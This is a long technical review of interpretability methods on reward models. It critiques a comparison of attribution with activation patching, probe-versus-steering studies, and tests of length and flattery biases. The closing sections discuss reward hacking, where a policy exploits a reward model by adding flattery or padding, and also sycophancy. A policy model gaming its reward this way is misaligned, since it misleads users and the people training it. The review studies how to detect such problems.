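Nadaf's comparison of direct attribution with activation patching appears to be the only published one on reward models. UNPACK agreed closely with ablation in language models, but Nadaf found correlations from −0.45 to +0.13 between the two methods in reward models. The experiment was small, and some details of its design alone could have lowered the agreement.

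### Six correlations

Nadaf tested two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (version 0.2) and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (version 0.1). *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the Skywork model's developers trained it on 80,000 preference pairs.

Nadaf used test pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The readouts covered all 695 pairs, but the comparison with patching covered only the first pair each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. For these three pairs, Nadaf ran noising patches from the rejected response into the chosen one, then ranked the 64 components twice, by the absolute size of their contribution to the score gap and by the absolute size of their patching effect.

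| Model | Category | Spearman ρ (one pair) | p-value | Crystallisation depth (200 pairs) | Average score gap (200 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | 0.90 | 6.4 |
| Skywork | Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| Skywork | Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | 0.90 | 9.4 |
| ArmoRM | Helpfulness | −0.282 | 0.024 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| ArmoRM | Correctness | +0.125 | 0.325 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
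| ArmoRM | Safety | +0.075 | 0.556 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The average correlation is −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Four of the six values are negative, and three of those are significant at the 5% level. Nadaf reports only three negative values and two significant ones in the caption, and describes the correlations as "never positive" on the library's web page, which is true of the two averages but not of the six values. These slips don't affect the main finding, since even the highest correlation is close to zero.

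The p-values treat the 64 components as independent observations, but neighbouring layers often behave alike, so the effective sample is smaller than 64. With six tests, a cautious threshold would be 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and only Skywork's helpfulness pair passes it. Each p-value also describes only the components within one pair, so it can't show that another pair would give a similar result.

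Nadaf acknowledges the single-pair problem and treats the individual values as point estimates, but considers the conclusion robust because it holds in all six cases. This is partly right. If the three Skywork pairs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average correlation would be −0.73 to +0.21. This interval is fairly good evidence against strong agreement between the two procedures, but weak evidence that the true correlation is negative.

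The measured agreement also depends on the choice of correlation. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation was +0.42 (p = 0.0005), but the Spearman correlation was only +0.125. Nadaf attributes the difference to single extreme components. If so, the two methods may have agreed on at least one large component but disagreed on the order of the rest. The top-k overlap between the two rankings would help settle this, but Nadaf doesn't report it.

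### Late layers by attribution, early layers by patching

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the two methods picked out opposite ends of the network. Nadaf numbers the layers from 0 to 31.

| Rank | Attribution | Patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

On Skywork's correctness pair, patching effects were largest in attention layers in the first half of the network: layer 11 (15.75), layer 9 (13.94) and layer 14 (13.03). The early components had unremarkable attributions, and the late MLPs had patching effects near zero. Nadaf reports the same kind of contrast for ArmoRM, with values about 300 times smaller.

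The lens adds up the same contributions that attribution measures, so Skywork's crystallisation depth of about 0.90 is not independent evidence for attribution. Early layers could still be essential, because the model has to process the words of a response before its last layers can turn the result into a score.

Depth alone could produce a negative correlation. If attributions generally grow with depth while patching effects shrink, the two rankings will be roughly reversed, even if both methods agree on which components stand out among their neighbours. McGrath and colleagues found in a language model that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Nadaf doesn't separate this depth trend from disagreement among neighbouring components. Correlating the two measures after removing the average trend with depth would help to do so, and would require no new model runs.

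### Redundancy and the last MLP

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. When a patch changes a late MLP, parallel paths compensate, but nothing downstream can make up for damage to the early layers. Nadaf also suggests that the disagreement is sharper in reward models than in language models because a single output leaves more room for redundant paths to compensate.

The suggestion about a single output is weak because most of the comparable studies of language models also measured one number, usually a logit or a logit difference, and Nadaf didn't run the comparison on a language model.

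Compensation by later components is well documented in language models, so redundancy is plausible for some of Skywork's late MLPs. But it can't explain the near-zero effect of MLP 31, which has the largest attribution. Every attention layer and every other MLP has already run before MLP 31, and only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it, so no other layer can compensate for a change in its output.

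If a researcher replaces MLP 31's output at the last token of the chosen response with its output at the last token of the rejected one, the projection onto w_r before normalisation must fall by exactly 5.60, the difference between the two contributions. Normalisation could rescale this change, but it would have to cancel nearly all of it to leave an effect close to zero. This suggests that the patch did not make this replacement. The argument follows from the architecture, and Nadaf does not consider it.

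### Which tokens the patch changes

Direct attribution uses each component's output at the last token only. According to Nadaf's appendix, the patch replaces a component's output at every position the two sequences share, copying position 1 to position 1, position 2 to position 2, and so on. If the rejected sequence is longer, the code cuts it to the length of the chosen one.

Nadaf considers this correct for two responses to the same prompt. It is harmless within the prompt, where both runs have identical activations because tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. But after the prompt, the result depends on which response is longer.

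Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens, the chosen response has 200 and the rejected response has 100. The patch then covers positions 1 to 150, but the score comes from position 250, where every patched component keeps its original output. MLP 31's outputs at the earlier positions can't affect the score, because no later attention layer carries them to position 250. Its patching effect is therefore exactly zero, however much it contributes to the score.

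If the chosen response instead ends at position 150 and the rejected response at position 250, the last token of the chosen response receives an activation from the middle of the rejected response, rather than the last-token activation that helped determine the rejected score. The effect could then be almost any size. The two methods compare the same pair of last-token activations only if the responses have equal lengths.

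If the rejected response was shorter, we would expect the late MLPs to have near-zero effects, as they did. MLP 30 and MLP 29 could still act through the few attention layers after them, but they too would lose their direct effect on the score. Nadaf doesn't give the response lengths, so this explanation is an inference.

The paired responses probably differed in length and wording. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) lists the sources of the RewardBench pairs. One subset pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with those from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and another pairs Llama-2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B.

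*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves a related result for features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split an activation into many rarely active parts. When an ablation edits only positions that a probe doesn't read, the probe misses the entire effect that a gradient estimate would assign to the ablation. The same problem can arise with whole components, because attribution and patching may measure what a component does at different positions in the text.

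### Effects larger than the score gap

Copying by position may also have inflated the effects of early components. MLP 0 receives only the token embedding and the output of the first attention layer, so its output at each position probably depends mostly on the token there. If the chosen response begins "Photosynthesis converts light" and the rejected one begins "Plants are green", the patched run combines the embedding of a token from "Photosynthesis" with an MLP output computed for "Plants". Similar mismatches continue through the response, giving the later layers combinations that ordinary text would not produce.

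The size of the effect also suggests that something went wrong. If a patch transferred everything that distinguishes the two responses, the chosen response's score would fall to the rejected response's score, so the effect would equal the gap. Skywork's average gap on helpfulness pairs was 6.4, but patching MLP 0 changed the score by 30.31, nearly five times as much. For a pair with an average gap, a fall of that size would leave the patched response about 24 points below the rejected one, so the model may have been scoring something closer to gibberish than to either response.

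This doesn't prove that the patched states were off-distribution. Nadaf doesn't report this pair's gap, which may have been larger than average. The lens also omits the final normalisation, so the gap and the patching effect may be on somewhat different scales. And a component's effect can be larger than the gap if other components normally offset part of it. For example, if one component adds 10 points to the gap and another subtracts 4, the gap is 6, but patching the first can change the score by 10.

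The problem may be milder in ArmoRM. If the factor of 300 applies to the largest effects, patching the model's most influential component changed the score by about 0.1, close to the average helpfulness gap of 0.08.

Nadaf's library includes a check for off-distribution states, but the paper reports no results from it for this comparison. The check fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's ordinary activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and calculates how far a patched activation a is from the mean:

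D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the check flags any activation with D above 2. That threshold looks far too low. For a Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the width of these models' residual streams, D² averages 4,096, so an ordinary activation would have a D of about 64 and the check would flag it. A better threshold would come from the distances of ordinary activations held out from fitting the distribution.

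Even a well-chosen threshold could miss this problem, because the inserted activation may look normal on its own. Checking the residual stream a few layers after the patch would be more likely to reveal an unusual combination.

### ArmoRM's average direction

The analysis of ArmoRM averages its 19 output directions, which Nadaf acknowledges is only an approximation. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how ArmoRM turns the ratings r_i into a score R for a response to prompt x:

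r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbose

R = Σ g_i(x) r′_i

The first step subtracts a multiple λ_i of the verbosity rating from each rating, because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. The developers chose each λ_i so that the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. In the second step, a small network called the gate assigns non-negative weights g_i(x) that add up to 1. The weights depend on the prompt, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous than when it is a maths problem.

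The average direction can give a component's contribution the wrong sign. Suppose a model has only two ratings, helpfulness and verbosity, and a component raises them by 0.02 and 0.06. Its contribution along the average direction is +0.04. If all the gate's weight is on helpfulness and λ is 0.5, its actual contribution is 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.06 = −0.01.

Nadaf avoids replacing the gate with a single direction because the weights vary between prompts. But the two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so the weights are the same for both. Each pair therefore has an exact reward direction:

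w(x) = Σ g_i(x) (w_i − λ_i w_verbose)

Here w_i is the output direction for rating i. With w(x), researchers could analyse ArmoRM's actual score for each pair almost as easily as Skywork's.

The average direction probably isn't the main reason the methods disagree, since Nadaf defines both the attributions and the patching effects along it.

The averaging affects the interpretation of crystallisation depth. Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its multi-objective design, including the gate. But the lens leaves out the gate, and ArmoRM's transformer layers came from an ordinary single-score reward model and stayed frozen while the new output layers were trained. The early crystallisation must therefore come from those original layers or from the average direction used to read them. Applying the original single-score head to the same layers would show which is responsible.

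### Only one direction of patching

Nadaf's library can also run denoising and zero ablation, but the comparison reports only noising, which tends to miss redundant components that denoising can find. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* also proves that, in some cases, swapping in the other input's value for any one of several components reverses a decision, while removing any one of them never does.

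Denoising would be a simple test of Nadaf's explanation. If Skywork's late MLPs have little effect because each can substitute for the others, inserting just one MLP's value from the chosen response into the rejected run should raise the score. The late MLPs would move up the patching ranking, and that ranking should correlate more strongly with attribution. If they still had no effect with correctly matched tokens, redundancy would be a poor explanation.

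### Other studies of preferences

No one appears to have published a replication or later version of Nadaf's comparison. The closest work on reward models is by Tanwar and Atanasova, who trained 54 small ones from GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on data about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Their readout was each MLP neuron's average activation on the relevant data. They then set the top 10% of neurons to zero.

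Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points in the models trained for harmlessness, and accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points in the models trained for helpfulness. This generally did more damage than removing random neurons or those whose activations differed most from the base model's, although it had little effect in GPT-2 Large. A simple readout can therefore find a group of neurons that matters, even if it would be poor at ranking them individually.

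However, the test favoured this readout because setting a neuron to zero changes it more if its activation is normally large. Choosing the most active neurons therefore also chooses the largest interventions. Mean ablation would reduce this advantage, but Tanwar and Atanasova decided against it because its results varied more between models.

The damage may also have been less specific than Tanwar and Atanasova suggest. In the harmlessness models, accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on prompts that a model should refuse and rose from 6% to 33% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They conclude that the neurons promote harmlessness and suppress helpfulness. But both figures moved towards 50%, the accuracy of random scoring, as did most of their other results on pairs of responses. Making the scores less reliable in general would have the same effect. The ablation also pushed scores closer to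 zero, which is consistent with both explanations.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, reports that a readout and patching agree when comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which are language models rather than reward models. On 80 preference pairs, patching one layer's states from the tuned model into the base model most increased the base model's preference for the preferred response when the layer was in the middle of the network. A regression on how far each layer's states differed between the two models also singled out layer 8.

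Chaudhury fitted the regression to the patching effects, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The coefficient for layer 8 was also negative (−0.18), so larger differences between the models went with smaller gains.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched individual attention heads in three language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using tasks about lying and about agreeing with a user's false claim. The patching effects correlated at 0.41 to 0.61 with a readout of how much each head's activation differed between the two conditions. This readout differs from direct attribution, and the study ranked heads instead of whole layers, but it shows that readouts and patching can agree moderately well in models as large as Nadaf's.

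Reward models may be different, but nobody has tested this under comparable conditions. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes using activations to find the parts of a reward model that handle rare cases, then checking those parts with patching, but it reports no experiments.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better comparison would start with pairs that have the same number of tokens and, like the inputs in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), differ in only one respect. For a reward model, a researcher could replace "Paris" with "Lyon" in an answer about France's capital, or a flattering phrase with a neutral one of the same length.

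Broader attributes such as tone are harder to isolate. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rewrite responses to change one attribute, but they warn that the rewrites are imperfect. A rewrite that removes flattery might also shorten the answer, so the researcher would need to check for unintended changes.

With such pairs, the experiment could proceed as follows:

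1. Patch each component at the last token only. The result for the last MLP should match its direct attribution, apart from the normalisation. If it doesn't, the code has an error.
2. Patch the earlier response tokens only, then all response tokens together. This shows how much of a component's effect depends on what it writes before the last token.
3. Use path patching to change only the direct path from each component to the reward head, then the paths through later components. Record how the later components' own contributions change.
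4. Repeat these steps with denoising, and with mean ablation.
5. Calculate a separate correlation for each pair, and obtain a confidence interval for the average by resampling the pairs.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) already uses part of this design on language models. It ranks attention heads by their direct attribution at the last token of the prompt, then ablates or patches the head outputs at that token, in both directions. The readout and the intervention therefore use the same vectors.

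Some preference pairs will never line up word for word. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) works around this by averaging a head's activations over chosen positions in the preferred responses and inserting the average at each chosen position in the other run. This avoids pairing unrelated words, but it loses whatever the head does at particular words.

The explanations predict different results:

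| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Mismatched tokens | The late MLPs regain large patching effects when the patch uses matching last tokens |
| Early components supply information to later ones | Direct paths agree with attribution, and the later components' contributions to the gap shrink after a patch |
| Later components compensate | Direct paths agree with attribution, but the later components' contributions offset part of the loss |
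| Redundant components | Late MLPs have larger effects in denoising than in noising |
| Off-distribution states | Effects larger than the score gap become rare when the responses differ by only a few words |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and how much each contributes could differ between Skywork and ArmoRM. Nadaf's six correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If that is typical, a manageable 100 pairs would give the average correlation a margin of error of about 0.04, small enough to distinguish a value of −0.256 from zero.

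## Directions that can be read but do not drive the output

Ranking a model's components does not show what they represent. To study a concept such as flattery, researchers usually look for a direction in the residual stream that represents it, regardless of which components write along that direction. Observation and intervention can disagree about directions too, because a direction can predict a concept almost perfectly even when changing the state along it barely affects the output.

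### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states. The researcher labels texts for a concept, runs the model on each one, saves the state h at a chosen layer and token, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

P(concept present) = σ(w · h + b)

comes close to the labels. The model itself stays unchanged, so the probe is a readout. The usual measure of success is the area under the ROC curve on new texts.

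The mean difference is a simpler way to get a direction. It is the average state with the concept minus the average state without it, and it can differ from the probe direction. Suppose flattery F is 0 or 1, length L varies independently, and the state is (F + L, L). The probe direction (1, −1) recovers flattery exactly because the subtraction cancels length, while the mean difference is (1, 0). An unflattering response of length 3 has the state (3, 3). Adding the mean difference gives (4, 3), the state of a flattering response of the same length. Adding the probe direction gives (4, 2), because the −1 that cancels length when reading the state also lowers the length to 2 when added to it. The flattery value becomes 2, which no response has.

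Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters. They built a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance of the states within each class. A small λ gives a probe and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They tried the family on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and adjusted the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked best closer to the mean difference than probing did. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept.

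### Present, used and steerable

Three claims about a direction need different tests:

- The information is present if a probe can predict the concept on new texts. The new texts should differ in topic and wording from the training texts, so that the probe can't succeed through a shortcut.
- The model uses the information if its output on ordinary inputs depends on it. A researcher can erase the direction, as in causal basis extraction, or replace the state's value along it with the value from a matched input, and compare the result with the same edit along random directions.
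- The direction can steer the model if adding a multiple of it moves the output as predicted. The test should cover several strengths and both signs, and include random directions of the same length.

A model can contain information that it doesn't use because no later component reads it. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), writing a direction into layer 8 promoted an unrelated token by a factor of only 1.1. With a unit at layer 10 that read the direction and wrote towards that token, the factor was 3.5. The unit had no effect on its own.

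Steering can also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as in the subspace illusion. Swapping in values from matched inputs is usually better evidence that the model normally uses a direction than adding an arbitrary amount of that direction, because the model itself produces the swapped values.

### A truth probe split into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to deceive when labeling factual statements "True" or "False", and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an area under the curve of 0.98.

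They used a sparse autoencoder to write each state as a sum of features, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is a fixed direction and fᵢ is the feature's activation on the text. They ranked the 16,384 features by |w · dᵢ|, the alignment with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.10, and 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped.

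| What they removed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Removing the most aligned features took away 13.9% of the state's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high on both lists. A weak edit therefore doesn't explain the low figure for the most aligned features.

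The paper's title overstates this result. Removing the whole probe direction flipped more answers than removing any of the feature sets, so the model does use the direction. Ranking features by alignment alone failed, but that ranking ignores how active each feature is. Nadaf's library offers the same kind of score for reward models, w_r · d_i, and Nadaf presents not having to run the model as an advantage. A feature that never activates can have a high score and contribute nothing to any reward. Multiplying the score by the feature's activation, f_i, would fix this, but the result would still be direct attribution, with the same limits it has for components.

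### Two steering attempts that failed

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have realised. They took the mean difference between "paper" and "realised" prompts at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B as a direction. The realised version of a pair scored higher along this direction in 91% of new pairs from the same set, and in 81% of pairs that asked the model to choose a wager or an investment risk.

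They then added the direction at the last token while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. Pushes towards "realised" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but a push towards "paper" also raised it, by 12. The median change was zero at every strength.

Walsh and Barkett's sign-reversal test does not rule out that the push was too weak. They argue that even a weak push should have reversed its effect when they reversed its sign, but if the effect was too small to detect, its reversal would be too. Their positive control was also inconclusive. When they asked the model to label each prompt as paper or realised, a push of 100 raised the share of "realised" answers from 14% to 20%, and a push of −100 lowered it to 12%. The direction had some effect, but the model was close to chance on this task even without steering.

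Another limitation is that the experiment edited only the last token. Later layers could still read from the earlier tokens whether the loss was paper or realised. Better evidence comes from unsteered matched pairs, where a larger difference along the direction did not go with a larger difference in wager (r = 0.07). But that correlation would also be near zero if the direction moved every wager by about the same amount. The experiment shows that this edit is a poor way to control the wager, but it leaves open whether Gemma uses the information.

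Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a readable direction starts to affect the answer. The study covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Probes had an area under the curve of at least 0.99 from training step 1,000 onwards in every model. But adding the probe direction to the state had no more effect than adding random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Four of the other five effects went the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps. At Xun's threshold, chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48, so any single exception is weak evidence.

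The early steering failures are unsurprising because the 12-billion-parameter model's later layers had probably not yet learned to use the information. At step 1,000, the model's own answer scores were barely better than chance. By the end of training, those scores had an area under the curve of 0.91, but steering still had no effect.

The size of the push is probably not the main problem. Xun points out that random directions of the same length served as a control, but this doesn't settle the question, because if a push is too small to matter, a random one of that size will do nothing either. The sizes of the push and the measurement noise are better evidence. At the end of training, the largest model's state typically had a component of about 2.16 along the probe direction, and Xun added 1. The measurement noise was about 0.033 logits. If the response is linear, and the push's effect was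 small enough to be hidden by that noise, the whole component could move the answer by only about 0.07 logits.

The choice of direction could explain why steering failed in Xun's experiments. Xun steered only along probe weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found to be worse for steering than directions nearer the mean difference. Xun's results are therefore good evidence that a probe's accuracy doesn't make its weights useful for steering, but weaker evidence that the models ignore the information the probe reads.

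*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways to choose a direction for correct answers, including probe weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. None consistently improved success on new questions, though the tests were small.

### Emotion in speech models

Peng and Nuchged (2026) provide a more convincing null result in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*. They asked five speech models to identify a speaker's emotion from four options, using two collections of acted recordings. The models answered correctly 47.4% of the time on average, but a linear classifier on the hidden state at the same token was correct 75.2% of the time.

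Part of this gap came from how the models turned option scores into answers. For example, Qwen2-Audio answered 70% of one collection correctly, while a fitted rule using only its four option scores reached 90%. The rest of the gap involved information those scores didn't contain.

A state can directly change the options' relative scores only along the output weights for the four option letters. Peng and Nuchged call directions at right angles to those weights "readout-external". In a reward model with a single output, the equivalent would be directions at right angles to w_r. Peng and Nuchged found three readout-external directions from which a classifier could identify the emotion in new speakers with 48% to 95% accuracy, depending on the model and collection.

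To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers paired recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. At a middle or late layer, they replaced one state's components along four directions with the other state's components. Swapping the part along the output weights changed an extra 1.8% to 36.3% of answers compared with swapping random directions. Swapping the readout-external part changed at most an extra 2.1%.

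This design avoids several weaknesses of the steering studies. The inserted values came from real recordings, the comparison directions had the same dimension, and replacing the whole state confirmed that changes at that layer could affect the answer. But the directions that were not replaced kept the original emotion, so the models may have had a redundant copy to rely on.

The choice of layer also favoured the output weights, because Peng and Nuchged picked the layer where the logit lens identified emotions best. By that layer, the information has already moved into the directions that the output weights read. In one model and collection, they repeated the swap at eight layers. The readout-external part had its largest effect at layer 20, where it moved answers towards the other recording's emotion as often as the output-aligned part did. Its effect shrank closer to the output. The model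 therefore used some of the readout-external information, though a test at one layer could not have shown this.

### Steering that works without a clear readout

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Adding a function vector to a model's hidden state makes the model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that one such vector made an instruction-tuned Llama model give a word's first letter with 96% accuracy, while the logit lens decoded the answer only 4.7% of the time. A vector that carries an instruction need not resemble the answer. The logit lens is also a narrow test, and a trained probe might have found the information.

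Steering can succeed and still change more than the intended concept. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreeing with users. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed both of two opposite opinions, but it also fell by 14% on correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. The two kinds of agreement occupied largely separate parts of the residual stream, and Buchan concludes that the model's distinction between them was readable but not writable. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Buchan steered along the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, which would not be expected to separate the two kinds of agreement.

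### Six concepts in two reward models

In Nadaf's reward-model study, the readout and the intervention appear to agree. For each of six concepts, Nadaf took pairs of texts that differ in the concept, averaged the differences between their hidden states, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. The readout, which Nadaf calls alignment, is the cosine between v and w_r. For the intervention, Nadaf added αv to the last token's state, with α between −2 and 2, and measured the slope of the reward against α.

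| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
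| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

On Skywork the two orders are identical, and Nadaf treats the straight dose-response lines as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts linearly. But the result depends on where the vector goes in. The library adds it at the final layer by default, and Nadaf mentions no other choice for these results. At that point only the normalisation and the reward head remain. Leaving the normalisation aside,

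r(h + αv) − r(h) = α (w_r · v) = α ‖w_r‖ cos(w_r, v)

The response must be a straight line whose slope is the alignment times the length of w_r, so six random vectors would show the same agreement between slope and alignment. The formula predicts a constant ratio of slope to alignment, and on Skywork the ratio varies by less than 5%. That would be surprising if the vectors had passed through many nonlinear layers, so Nadaf appears to have used the final layer.

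The alignments contain little causal information either. At the final layer, w_r · v is proportional to the average score gap between the two texts in each pair, again apart from the normalisation. A positive alignment therefore means roughly that Skywork scored the texts with the concept higher, which a researcher could learn by scoring them. Oddly, confidence and hedging both have positive alignments of similar size, though they are near opposites. The six directions may share a component that has little to do with their labels, such as the general quality of the example texts.

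ArmoRM's figures agree less closely. The signs match for all six concepts, but the rank correlation is about 0.75 and the ratio varies by more than a factor of two, possibly because the alignments again use ArmoRM's average output direction instead of the direction that produces its actual score. The small alignments are therefore weak evidence for Nadaf's conclusion that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept.

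Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran the control that the reward-model experiment lacks. They averaged the hidden states for requests that need a given tool, such as a calendar or a weather service, and steered along the difference between two tools' averages. In eight models, this switched the call to the chosen tool for 56% to 78% of pairs. They then removed the part of the steering direction that lies along the output weights for the tools' names. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched, so steering there had mostly raised the score of the tool's name. At the middle layers where steering had its greatest advantage over the output weights, 92% to 100% of the switches remained.

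Skywork is built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, so the same test should be practical for a reward model. A researcher could extract a flattery direction at a middle layer, remove its component along w_r, rescale it to its original length and add it to the activations at that layer. If the reward still rose more than it did for random directions, later layers must have converted the flattery signal into reward.

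## What each method can establish about a reward model's safety

Even if steering showed that a reward model's later layers turn a flattery signal into reward, it would not establish whether the model rewards flattery in real answers or which components are responsible. Nor would it show whether deleting those components would help or others would do the same job, or whether a policy trained on the model's rewards would learn to flatter. Each of these safety claims needs its own evidence.

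| Claim | What a readout adds | What patching adds | What a scrubbing test adds | What none of them shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reward responds to flattery | Directions and components to examine | Little beyond scoring the texts | Little beyond scoring the texts | That the texts differ only in flattery |
| MLP 20 carries the response | What MLP 20 writes directly to the score | How the score moves when MLP 20's value changes | Whether the account of what MLP 20 detects holds up | The same result on other kinds of text |
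| Removing MLP 20 fixes the problem | The direct part of the change | The full effect of one particular edit | Whether MLP 20 did anything besides reward flattery | That untested abilities survive |
| Nothing else does the same | Other components that write the difference | Backups, if the researcher patches several components together | Whether everything outside the explanation can vary freely | That no other route exists on untested inputs |
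| A policy will not exploit the reward | Weak points to watch | Weak points that move the score | How complete the explanation is on ordinary answers | What training will find |

The scrubbing column remains hypothetical for reward models.

### Responses to an attribute

The first claim is about texts and scores, so a researcher can test it without looking inside the model. But the test needs texts that differ in only one respect, and these are hard to get. If the flattering answers in a dataset also contain fewer typos, their higher average score could come from the spelling.

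Reber and colleagues designed RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, for this problem. To allow for imperfect rewrites, they have GPT-4o rewrite each response once to change the attribute and again to restore it. They then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original:

effect = r(y₁) − r(y₀)

Here y₁ is the rewrite with the attribute and y₀ the one without it. The average over many responses is the estimated effect.

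One test of RATE added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should hardly affect a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives a difference of zero. Across the dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos were added, while the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages drifted away from zero.

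The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that unintended changes are equally likely whether a rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. Typo corrections fit these assumptions well. Changes in length may not when the attribute is flattery, because adding flattery tends to lengthen an answer and removing it tends to shorten one. If the two rewrites differ by 20 words and the reward rises by 0.01 points per word, RATE's estimate of the effect of flattery would include 0.2 points caused by length.

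RATE can also estimate the effect separately for responses that already have the attribute and for those that lack it. The estimate for responses that lack it seems more relevant to reward hacking, since the worry is that a policy will add flattery to answers that had none.

On several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such averages, but that can't be true of every model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct one of about 480. An older model based on DeBERTa scored the correct solution higher than the wrong one 49.5% of the time,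 no better than guessing, but it scored the padded version higher 83.7% of the time.

The four newer models had the opposite bias. Padding the correct solution made them 8 to 25 percentage points less likely to prefer it. Yet their scores on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, correlated positively with length (0.27 to 0.47). Anyone relying on the correlation alone would have concluded that these models reward padding. But the padded solutions came from a single rewrite by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the design that RATE was meant to improve on, so the rewriter may have made them worse in other ways. Comparing the padded solutions with shortened rewrites of them would be a useful check.

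Readouts can mislead here too. In Nadaf's study, agreement was the concept most aligned with Skywork's reward direction, which suggests the model rewards it. But in a separate test, Skywork scored sycophantic answers far below neutral ones. Agreement and sycophancy differ, and the test used only two pairs, so neither result establishes much.

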